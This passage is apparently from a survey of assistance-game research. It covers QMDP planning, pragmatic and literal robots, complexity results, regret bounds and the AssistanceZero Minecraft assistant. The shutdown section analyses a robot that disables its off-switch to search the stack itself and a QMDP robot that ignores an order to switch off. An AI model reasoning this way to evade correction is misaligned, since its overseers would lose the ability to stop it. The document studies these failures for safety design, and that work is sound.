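The exact planner must choose one action for all the θ that are still possible, so evidence that narrows the belief helps it choose. QMDP picks a separate best action for each θ, as if the true θ will be known. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible future beliefs equals the present belief. The QMDP expression is a weighted sum of the probabilities in a belief, so its average is the same however informative the machine's observations are.

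Suppose the crust is ready, Alice is home, and the three fillings are equally likely. Each step of delay reduces the reward by 1, and asking Alice reduces it by another 0.5 because it interrupts her. Guessing is worth 3.3 and asking is worth 8.5. Waiting a step and then asking is worth 7.5, but QMDP values waiting at 9 because it assumes the robot will know the filling by then, so the robot waits. If Alice does nothing that reveals what she wants, the robot repeats this calculation at every step and never makes the pie.

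QMDP keeps options open. It makes the crust first because all three pies need one, and it avoids an irreversible choice that would be bad under some θ. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a "delayed specification" game, in which the machine can learn nothing about its reward before some time t and knows it fully afterwards. The best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to optimise a range of possible rewards later. If t is one step away, QMDP's assumption about when it will learn θ is true, and keeping options open in this way is exactly right.

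### Sharing control of a robot arm

The assumption is also fairly harmless when people continually supply evidence without being asked, as in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control the same machine or work side by side. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) studied people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm with a fork towards a bite of food. The robot did not know which bite the person wanted. Solving the POMDP exactly was infeasible because positions and movements were continuous.

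Most earlier systems predicted a single goal and gave no help until they were confident of it. In the feeding task, such a system assisted only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. The QMDP system turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites at once. Users said this early help was the most useful, because getting the fork into position took the most time.

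People finished faster and used the joystick less with QMDP, both in feeding and in a simpler grasping task. They preferred it for feeding but had no clear preference for grasping. In a third task, a person wrapped boxes while the robot stamped other boxes. With QMDP, people spent less time idle and in collision with the robot, but results for total time were mixed because a robot that commits to one goal can use a better motion planner.

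Javdani and colleagues see it as an advantage that QMDP "will not oppose the user to gather information". An arm that moved the wrong way to see whether its user objected might learn faster, but it would be frustrating to use. Without such experiments, though, the arm can get stuck. If the hand is exactly halfway between two equally likely goals, no movement helps with both, so the arm gives no assistance until the user moves.

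An earlier paper on the method, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), simplifies planning further by assuming that the user will stop steering and the robot will finish the task alone. The robot can then estimate the remaining cost without a model of the user, but it still needs one to update its belief about the user's goal. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes the system as treating the user as an approximately optimal controller with some randomness. The system also assumes that people don't change what they do in response to the help. If a user sees the fork moving the right way and lets go of the joystick, the robot gets less evidence about which bite they want, even though several may still be in view.

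A 2010 result by Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which Javdani and colleagues cite, gives some theoretical support for planning one step at a time. It concerns assistants that suggest actions for a user to accept or reject. Choosing the best suggestions is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, but a simple greedy policy loses only a bounded amount compared with the best possible policy.

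### Literal and pragmatic robots

QMDP concerns what the robot expects to learn later. How much it learns from the current step depends on how it interprets the person's action. A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, while a pragmatic one, as in the office-supplies game, assumes that they are partly teaching it.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built the second assumption into the Boltzmann rule:

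P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴹ, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ))

The value Q now depends on b, the robot's belief, because an action that corrects a wrong belief leads to better help later. The person wants dinner, and gives informative signals only as far as a better-informed robot helps get it made. In the model's simulated kitchen, the person waits instead of adding spinach, and a pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, because anyone making salad would have added the spinach.

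The definition is circular because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which in turn depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task, looking for a policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. They assume that the person can tell what the robot believes, and they treat the person's mistakes about this as noise.

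More than one consistent pair of human and robot policies may exist. If a person has a blue button and a red one, pressing blue could mean "bring the blue object", or it could mean "bring the red object", as long as the person and the robot both expect that. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the equations don't require the robot to do so. The method is also still a form of POMDP planning, so it remains intractable for large problems.

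### When one step is enough

One of its inventors, Jaime Fernández Fisac, has since found a class of games in which pragmatic interpretation takes little computation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend QMDP to two players. They treat the current step as uncertain and value everything after it as if both players knew the goal. The robot then reasons through four levels:

- H0 is a person who works as if alone and follows the Boltzmann rule.
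- R1 is a literal robot that expects to meet H0.
- H2 is a person who predicts how R1 will respond to each possible action.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot that expects to meet H2.

Designers build only R3, which simulates the rest.

In the block-stacking example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks. A wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

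Let b be the literal robot's initial belief in the wide shape. A perfectly rational person working alone always plays at the side if they want the wide shape. If they want the tall one, both moves are equally good, so they play at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape is:

b ÷ (b + (1 − b) ÷ 2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

If the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that the person wants the wide shape, seeing them play at the side raises that belief only to one third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes it. If the person plays on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts its block at the side, so someone who wants the wide shape gets the tall one whichever move they make.

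The limit comes from the number of optimal moves, not from noise. Suppose k moves are optimal for the true goal and m for one rival, and the robot's prior beliefs in the two goals are b and b′. If the person makes a move that is optimal for both, the belief in the true goal can rise no higher than mb ÷ (mb + kb′). When k and m are equal, the move doesn't help a literal robot tell the two goals apart.

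A person who anticipates the literal robot is no longer indifferent between the two moves. Suppose b = 0.2 and R1 is itself a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1. R1 finishes the tall shape with probability 0.88 after a block on top, when it is sure the person wants that shape, but with probability only 0.66 after a block at the side, when it is unsure. Someone who wants the tall shape should therefore play on top, where the expected reward is 1.76 instead of 1.32. Someone who wants the wide shape should still play at the side, so R3 can interpret a block there as a request for the wide shape.

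This works only if the person is fairly careful. With the same numbers, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape to only 0.31 if the person's β is 1, but to 0.71 if it is 5. The belief passes 0.5 when β is about 2.7. The imagined R1 must also sometimes make mistakes. If it always took its best action, it would finish the tall shape after either move, and someone who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer one move over the other.

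Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game "action-separable" if it meets two conditions. Every goal must have a best signalling action for H2 that is not also best for another goal, and signalling must not reduce the reward the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. In such a game, H2's action reveals the goal to the robot in one step, as QMDP optimistically assumes will happen, and the pair earns the full-information reward. No strategy can earn more, so R3 and H2 are optimal for the whole task, however long it is.

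The algorithm tests both conditions and reports failure if either does not hold. Once the known-goal values are available, its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

Many assistance games fail the test. A game with more goals than human actions cannot pass, because each goal needs its own signal. The office-supplies game fails for two reasons. It has infinitely many values of θ but only three ways to make two items, and the person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 in reward to send the better signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case where an action narrows down the possible goals without identifying one.

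The evidence for the method is a calculation on this two-shape example, with no human participants. It confirms, across a range of starting beliefs and levels of human rationality, that the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b ÷ (1 + b) while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1. The example merges equivalent moves, such as placements that differ only by a rotation, which avoids the Boltzmann rule's problem with duplicate options. A robot working with real objects would have to decide for itself which moves are equivalent.

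### People who do not teach

What happens if people simply get on with the task? Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a pragmatic robot then has more to lose. In any game where both players share a payoff, they rank the four pairings from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pragmatic robot, person who teaches
2. literal robot, person who teaches
3. literal robot, person who acts as if alone
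4. pragmatic robot, person who acts as if alone

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, which puts the first pairing above the second. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a person who acts as if alone, which puts the second above the third. The literal robot is the best response to a person who acts as if alone, which puts the third above the fourth.

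In the blocks example, suppose people are perfectly rational and want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time, as the robot believes. The table gives the share of games in which they get the shape they want.

| | Person who acts as if alone | Person who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape plays at the side without intending it as a signal.

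Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people, which other researchers had collected. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. There were three colours, and each could be safe or lose them 2 points. In half of the experiment, participants only had to score points. In the other half, they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would earn the learner's points as a bonus. These people often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

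As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot inferred the reward less accurately from people who were not teaching than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

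Part of the explanation is that real teachers vary. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

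Giving the robot a more accurate model did not help. A mixture of the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's moves much better, yet a robot that used it inferred rewards no better. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict actions better and still infer goals worse. Recast in the kitchen, their example has three risotto evenings, on which the cook first reaches for rice twice and stock once, and six soup evenings, with stock twice and an onion four times. Rice and onion always reveal the dish. A model that matches these frequencies gives the cook a one-third chance of starting with stock under either dish, so stock tells it nothing. A worse model, which makes stock twice as likely under soup, guesses the dish better on the three stock evenings. (The paper misprints one exponent, but the result holds.)

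The example depends on a prior that treats the dishes as equally common, although soup was twice as common. With the right prior, the accurate model would do better. The theorem is therefore a warning that errors in one part of a model can cancel errors in another, so fixing only one can make the robot perform worse.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots give people more control, whether or not the model of the person is accurate. In the block game, someone who wants the wide shape can always get it from a pragmatic robot, but no move will get it from a literal robot with b = 0.2. With a pragmatic robot, a person who dislikes the result of one game can also play differently in the next.

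Which side is right depends partly on how accurate the robot's prior is. If the prior is accurate and people ignore it, the literal robot builds the right shape more often. If the prior is wrong, the pragmatic robot can do better. Suppose the robot still gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, but people want it half the time. Even if none of them teaches, the literal robot is right in 50 per cent of games and the pragmatic one in 75 per cent. The two robots do equally well when people want the wide shape one third of the time. The reply is therefore strongest when the machine starts out confident and mistaken, which is the case that matters for a safety argument, but no one has yet shown that ordinary users discover the signals. Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human instead, by making robots simple enough for people to teach.

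"Corrigible" also has a narrow meaning in this exchange. The person can direct the pragmatic robot to any goal on its list in one step, but the result does not cover goals missing from the list or an order to stop.

### Shutdown orders over many steps

A longer horizon can make a robot more willing to ask. Suppose a new stack of papers arrives every week for ten weeks, and the stacks are either all clutter or all important. Clearing a stack is worth 10 if it is clutter and −20 if it is important. The robot starts 70 per cent sure that the stacks are clutter, and it loses 7 each time it consults its rational owner. A robot that considers one week at a time never asks, because the answer is worth only 6 to it, and it earns 10 on average over the ten weeks. A robot that plans for all ten weeks asks in the first week, has no reason to ask again, and earns 63 on average.

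A longer horizon also gives the robot other ways to learn, which the off-switch game leaves out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. Whether the robot does better by using these than by deferring to its owner depends on how reliable they are. Suppose the robot can search the stack and would find an important document, if there is one, with probability q. Disabling the switch, searching, and clearing the stack unless it finds something is worth 1 + 6q. Letting the noisy owner with β = 0.1 decide is worth 4.4, so bypassing the owner is better once q exceeds 57 per cent. With a rational owner, deferring is worth 7, and no search can do better.

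If the robot can search before it announces its plan, it doesn't need to disable anything unless the owner might interrupt the search by mistake. A fallible owner might do so, and the one-decision theorem doesn't cover what the robot does in the steps before it asks.

The shortcuts can make a robot worse at deferring than exact planning would. In a two-phase system, the robot has stopped learning by the time it acts, so it calculates no benefit from waiting for the owner's decision, just like a robot with a single reward estimate.

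QMDP chooses the wrong action after an order to stop. If the noisy owner hears the plan and tells the robot to switch off, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of clutter from 0.7 to 0.42, and clearing the stack is now worth −7.5. A robot with no other source of information should switch off, which is worth 0. But a QMDP robot that is able to stay on expects to know after one more step whether the papers are clutter. It would clear the stack only if they were, so it values staying on at 0.42 × 10, or 4.2, and ignores the order. If it receives no new information, it repeats the calculation and stays on again.

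This resembles the argument about fully updated deference, in which a machine resists shutdown because it really can finish learning, but the QMDP robot resists because its planner always assumes that learning is about to finish. An exact planner without further evidence would comply, so the approximation causes this failure. Designers who use QMDP would need to handle shutdown orders outside the planner, as Carey recommends for other reasons.

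Theory for long interactions is still at an early stage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated games, but it limits only the total value lost, so an assistant could meet it and still override its user in some rounds.

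## Small finite sets of states, actions and goals

The work a planner does at each step depends on how many states, actions and goals there are, and exact methods need all three to be few enough to list. The number of goals is often the main limit, because the planner has to work out what the person would do under each one.

### Where the cost comes from

The most general version of the problem is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which two or more agents share a reward but each has private observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman first published in 2000, proves that solving a Dec-POMDP over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore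 solve every case in polynomial time, and this conclusion does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

The difficulty comes from private histories. An agent that receives one of two signals at each step could have seen any of 1,024 sequences after ten steps, and its policy must specify an action for each. If the agent has two actions to choose from, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign actions to these sequences for the next step alone, and the best assignment depends on what the other agent does.

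An assistance game is easier because it has only one piece of private information, θ, which the person learns at the start and which never changes. The reduction to a POMDP by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on this. Its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "reach for the rice if you want risotto and for an onion if you want soup". The person then follows the part of the rule that applies. The coordinator does not have to track private histories.

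The problem still takes a lot of computation because the coordinator has many options. At every step, it picks one of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules for the person and one of the machine's |Aᴹ| actions, which makes |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴹ| options. With three actions each and six recipes, that is 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options, and a seventh recipe raises it to 6,561.

Treating the person as part of the environment removes these rules, but exact planning can still be hard. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even with a finite set of goals, a known policy for the person and actions whose effects are fully predictable. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person secretly picks one condition from a list, and then the person and the assistant take turns setting switches, with the person choosing at random. The assistant succeeds if the secret condition holds at the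 end. The person's moves reveal nothing about that condition, so the assistant can be sure of success only if some strategy satisfies every condition at once, and it is hard to determine whether such a strategy exists. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", because people's actions usually reveal something about their goals.

### Computing the person's reply

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. Their planner evaluates complete plans for the robot, each specifying how the robot will respond to anything the person does. Because the person knows θ, the planner can calculate which action would serve the person best under a given plan for each θ, and ignore the others.

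Let σ be a plan that starts with the robot action aᴹ and continues with the plan σ[aᴴ] after the person does aᴴ. Its value in state s, if the goal is θ, is:

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max Q(aᴴ), with the maximum taken over the person's actions

Q(aᴴ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴹ) · V(σ[aᴴ], s′, θ), summed over the next states s′

This is the Bellman equation with the person's choice inside it. The planner works backwards from the last step, so at each step it has already computed the values of the follow-up plans.

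In the paper's cooking game, the person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, the person and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat first and then copy whatever the person prepared. Someone who wants a sandwich should start with bread, but someone who wants soup should start with tomatoes, because starting with bread would lead to two units of bread and no soup. The coordinator would have to consider 16 rules for the person here, including "tomatoes for a sandwich, bread for soup".

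The planner can handle each recipe separately because, once the robot's responses are fixed, the best way to ask for soup does not depend on how the same person would have asked for a sandwich. With six recipes and three actions, it compares 18 values for each plan and state instead of 729 rules, and it chooses only among the robot's |Aᴹ| actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

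The timings are for exact planning with two ingredients, which gives each player three actions. The table also lists the number of options the coordinator has at each step.

| Recipes | Coordinator's options | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
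| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The standard method used up 16 gigabytes at four recipes because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. A two-step plan has four choices, a first choice and a follow-up for each of the person's three possible actions. With 243 options for each choice, there are 243⁴ such plans, or about 3.5 billion, before the algorithm discards the inferior ones. If the options are only the robot's three actions, there are 81.

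The modified update removes the exponential dependence on the number of goals but not on the number of actions, because a plan must specify a response to each action the person might take. Adding a third ingredient raises the number of two-step plans from 81 to 1,024. It also raised the modified update's running time to five seconds, while the standard method did not finish in two hours.

Approximate planners can solve larger games. Point-based value iteration, for example, keeps only the plans that are best for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour and five ingredients, the standard version found a plan with a value of zero, while Malik and colleagues' modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients. They also modified a planner that samples possible futures instead of listing them. One of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states, so the set of states no longer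 had to be small. The set of goals still had to be small, as no timed comparison of exact methods went beyond six recipes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider this kind of planning too slow for a robot to do while helping someone.

### Imperfect cooks

The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. The modified update can drop that assumption, because the planner may replace the best action with an average over what the person is likely to do:

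V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | Q) · Q(aᴴ)

The person's choices can follow any model that depends only on the values Q, such as the Boltzmann rule. These values reflect how the robot will respond, so even a person who chooses noisily in this model is partly teaching the robot.

In the solutions, the person's actions clearly signal which dish they want. When the choice is between the sandwich and the soup, the robot starts with meat, and the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup or does nothing if they want a sandwich. A person working alone would have no reason to waste a turn, but here doing nothing is a clearer signal than preparing bread, which belongs to both recipes. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish. When the simulated person instead chose ingredients as if alone, and the robot expected this, the pairs failed up to half the time.

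Another simulation, with three ingredients and four recipes, varied both how the person behaved and what the robot expected. The table shows the percentage of games in which the pair made the right dish.

| Person's behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational person working as if alone | Robot expects a noisy person working as if alone |
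|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Rational, as if alone | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy, as if alone | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair robust to human error. The person's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's expectations. With people who taught, a "literal" robot, which expected a rational person working alone, did about as well as one that expected a teacher. This fits Milli and Dragan's later finding that literal robots learn well from people who teach. With rational people who did not teach, the literal robot had the correct model but succeeded slightly less often than the robot that expected a teacher (70 against 74 per cent). The correct model should be at least as good, so chance is the most likely explanation.

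Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that did not. The average difference in success across games with two to five recipes was not significant (p = 0.08), but with five recipes the robot that expected teaching did significantly better. Ten of the 12 participants preferred that robot overall, though many said they behaved in much the same way with both. The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" and which an "observer", so the study shows little about whether people teach a robot without being told that it is learning.

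### Learning a code over many rounds

All these planners start with a complete model of the game and the person. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask what a person and an assistant can learn by playing repeatedly. Their game has T rounds, each of which is a complete task. In each round, the person learns their current goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Because the goal can change every round, the assistant learns how to respond to each of the person's actions rather than gradually learning a single θ.

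Suppose there are N goals, the person has M_H actions and the assistant has M_A. A policy for the person assigns an action to every goal, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to every human action, so there are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. With six goals and three actions each, that is 19,683. The paper measures success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players actually earned)

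The fraction α, between 0 and 1, sets how demanding the comparison is. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the paper gives algorithms whose running time is polynomial in N, M_H, M_A and T, and whose regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The first step of the proof uses the same fact as Malik and colleagues' update, that the person's best action for each goal is easy to find once the assistant's responses are fixed. Only the assistant's policy then remains to be chosen. That policy works like a menu with one item for each human action, from which the person picks the item that best suits their goal. Adding an item to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one. This property is called submodularity, and efficient algorithms for maximizing functions that have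 it guarantee at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best value.

The other step deals with the two players learning separately. The person runs an algorithm that picks policies for both players and seldom changes them, which gives the assistant time to adapt. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which response has recently earned the most reward.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a list that together cover as many items as possible. Suppose that the person has k signals, that each of the assistant's actions satisfies some set of wishes, and that all wishes are equally common. Choosing the assistant's response to each signal is then the maximum coverage problem, which Uriel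 Feige showed in 1998 is NP-hard to approximate beyond this fraction. The limit holds even if the person's actions only send signals. This is a worst-case result, and many practical games may be easier.

The guarantee also requires the person to run an optimisation algorithm that a real chef could not carry out by hand. A second version reduces the regret to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, but it requires the players to agree on a random password in advance. To announce a change of policy, the person plays the password and then spells out the assistant's new policy in code. If each player has three actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the password is 26 actions long and the new policy takes three more. The assistant also has to see the true reward after every round, as if the chef scored every dinner honestly.

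It also matters that the goals are fixed before the game starts. If they can depend on the players' earlier actions, an opponent who chooses them can prevent the two learners from ever matching the best fixed pair of policies. With three signals and four goals, that fixed pair is right at least three quarters of the time, but the opponent can keep the learners from being right more than half the time. An assistant's past behaviour can change what people want, although people do not choose their goals to frustrate it.

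A guaranteed fraction of 0.63 can also allow serious mistakes. In the stack-of-papers example, where clearing a stack is worth 10 or −20, a rational owner who decides every time averages 7. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so −20 becomes 0, 10 becomes 1 and the owner's average becomes 0.9. The guaranteed average is then 0.63 × 0.9, or 0.57, which is about −2.9 on the original scale. A robot that clears every stack without consulting the owner averages 1, so it meets the guarantee even though it destroys a document three times in ten.

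### Goals made of many parts

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of goals may still be exponential in the number of parts that make up a goal. Such a running time is manageable for a list of recipes, but most goals are combinations, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a dinner involves ten independent choices with three options each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible dinners. With 20 choices there are about 3.5 billion, and storing one probability for each, at eight bytes apiece, takes 28 gigabytes. This problem applies to the modified Bellman update, to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms, and to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's one-step test.

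If the prior treats the parts of a goal as independent and each human action reveals something about only one part, the machine can keep a separate belief about each of the 20 parts, with three probabilities each. A single action that depends on several parts is enough to end this independence. For example, a cook who reaches for cream may be making a mild curry or a rich soup, so the machine can no longer treat spice and richness as independent after seeing it. The planner then has to sample goals or learn to search among them, as the Minecraft assistant does.

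A large set of goals can make help harder to compute without making it much worse. Fern and colleagues show that a greedy assistant that only suggests actions loses at most the entropy of the goal distribution, compared with an assistant that knows the goal. Entropy here measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. If each useful suggestion earns a bonus of 1 and the goal is one of 3.5 billion equally likely dinners, the bound is about 32 bonuses. Adding another three-way choice triples the number of goals but raises the bound by only about 1.6.

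Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' regret bounds do not depend on the number of goals, partly because regret is measured against the best pair of policies, which does worse as the number of goals grows. Suppose a million goals are equally common, the person has three signals, and only the exact right response earns any reward. Even the best pair can then serve only three of the million goals. A pair that matches it has no regret but is almost useless. When each task allows only a few signals, the number of things the person can express limits the help more than the learning algorithm does.

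### The size of the set and what it contains

Assuming a finite set of goals mainly saves computation, and none of the safety claims depends on it. In the office-supplies game, θ can be any number from 0 to 1. The theorem about waiting for a rational person holds whether the robot's belief covers two values or infinitely many.

The size of a set of goals doesn't determine whether it includes the true one. In the formal game, chance draws θ from a prior that both players know, so the true goal is always a candidate. A designer can't be sure that the true goal is in the set, even if the set is infinite. For example, a robot might consider infinitely many weightings of delay and distance from a laptop and still have no candidate for an owner who cares about her lap. A helper that considers only two recipes has all the candidates it needs if the cook only ever makes those two.

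The prior also matters, mainly in whether it gives the true goal any probability at all. Suppose the true goal starts with a probability of one in a million and a single rival has the rest. If each human action is three times as likely under the true goal as under the rival, the true goal becomes the more probable of the two after 13 actions. If the true goal starts at zero, its probability stays at zero however many actions are observed. With continuous θ, every exact value has probability zero, so the prior must instead give some probability to every interval around the true value, however narrow.

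Leaving the true value off the list is fairly harmless if a close value is on it. If θ is 0.49 and the office-supplies robot considers only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it can settle on 0.5 and correctly make 50 of each item. Coarser lists are riskier. Suppose the robot with the stack of papers considers only two values for clearing it, 10 and −20, and the true value is −2. It collects noisy readings centred on −2 and models the noise as equally large for both candidates. Because −2 is nearer to 10 than to −20, the robot becomes increasingly certain that the papers are clutter. With the noisy owner, it eventually clears them without asking. A list of every whole number from −20 to 10 would prevent this and still be finite.

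Even if the list of goals is complete and each has a positive prior probability, people may still be unable to correct the machine. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, both shapes are on the list, but the person sometimes cannot stop a literal robot from building the wrong one, and adding goals would not fix this.

Lists of actions can also be incomplete. If a person objects in a way the designer did not list, such as by walking out of the kitchen, the machine cannot assign that action a probability and learns nothing from it. A short list of machine actions does protect people, although this protection is not part of any theorem. A robot that can only prepare bread, meat or tomatoes can do no worse than spoil a meal, however wrong its beliefs are. Designers give up this protection when they let a machine do more.

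## A Minecraft assistant with 10^400 possible goals

A robot that can only prepare three ingredients can do little harm or good. Laidlaw and colleagues used an algorithm called AssistanceZero to train an assistant that can place or break any block within its reach in a small Minecraft world. It helps a person build a house whose plan only the person can see. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas exact solvers struggled with a handful of recipes.

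### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. At every step, each player can stay still, move one location, break a block or place one. Ten types at 1,100 locations make 11,000 placing actions. Breaking adds 1,100, and another 11,000 are reserved in the network for handing blocks to the other player, for a total of over 20,000. Players have a limited reach, so only a small share of these actions is possible at any moment. A game lasts up to 1,500 steps.

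The hidden θ is the finished house, with a block type for every location. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placing and breaking actions that would turn the present grid s into that house. Both players receive the reduction in this number as their reward:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its text makes clear that a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. Since the reward measures change, removing a correct block and putting it back earns nothing overall. The assistant therefore can't gain reward by repeating this, as the vacuum cleaner could by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again.

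The goals come from the CraftAssist dataset, for which participants in an earlier study built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down some of the larger houses and kept separate sets for training and testing. The 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals are all the grids that θ could describe, far more than the number of houses in any dataset. Real houses are much more regular than random grids, so a few of the person's actions can reveal a lot about the rest of the house. The assistant can dig out a foundation with hardly any inference, but it needs specific knowledge of the plan to add the final decorations.

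### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move earns and which position follows. In an assistance game it knows neither, because the reward depends on θ and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network takes in the history of the game so far, h, and has four outputs:

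- a policy, which gives a probability to each action the assistant could take;
- a value, which estimates the total discounted reward still to come;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type at each location of the finished house;
- a human-action prediction, which gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The search uses these outputs to play out possible futures. One simulation runs as follows.

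1. From the present history, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) ÷ (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average return that earlier simulations found for the action, π is the policy output, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising to the network but that the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the human-action prediction.
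3. It applies both actions to the grid and estimates the reward from the goal prediction.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited before. There it runs the network again and uses the value output in place of the rest of the game.
5. It adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average Q of every action on it.

During training, the assistant runs a search of 100 simulations before each move and then favours the actions the search visited most. Because there are so many possible actions, the search first picks a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then a location and a block type.

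During training, the program plays 256 games in parallel, 64 steps at a time, for 500 rounds, or about 8.2 million steps in all. After each round, it adjusts the policy output towards the search's choices, the value output towards the rewards that followed, the goal prediction towards the true house, and the action prediction towards the person's actual next action. To keep the network from overfitting to the houses it has seen most recently, a further term penalises the goal prediction for drifting from what the network predicted when it first played those steps. Removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25 to 18 per cent in a small test.

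By the end of training, the policy output matched most of what the search found, and an assistant that picked its moves from this output alone did as well as one that still searched. When the assistant played with people, Laidlaw and colleagues kept the search but cut it to 20 simulations, roughly the number that an older graphics card could run in real time.

### A separate belief for each location

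An exact belief would assign a probability to each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The goal prediction instead has 11,000 numbers, ten for each location. It is a factored belief, which gives a separate distribution for each part of the goal and omits how the parts depend on one another.

For predicting the reward of a step, nothing is lost. The distance d is a sum over locations, because the actions needed at one location don't depend on what the house has at another. Write dᵢ(x, k) for the number of actions that turn a block of type x at location i into type k. The expected reward under the full belief b is then:

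E[R] = Σ b(θ) Σᵢ [dᵢ(sᵢ, θᵢ) − dᵢ(s′ᵢ, θᵢ)], with the outer sum running over every house θ

Each bracket depends on θ only through the block at location i. All houses with the same type k at that location contribute the same amount, so their probabilities can be added together first. Calling that total pᵢ(k), the expression becomes:

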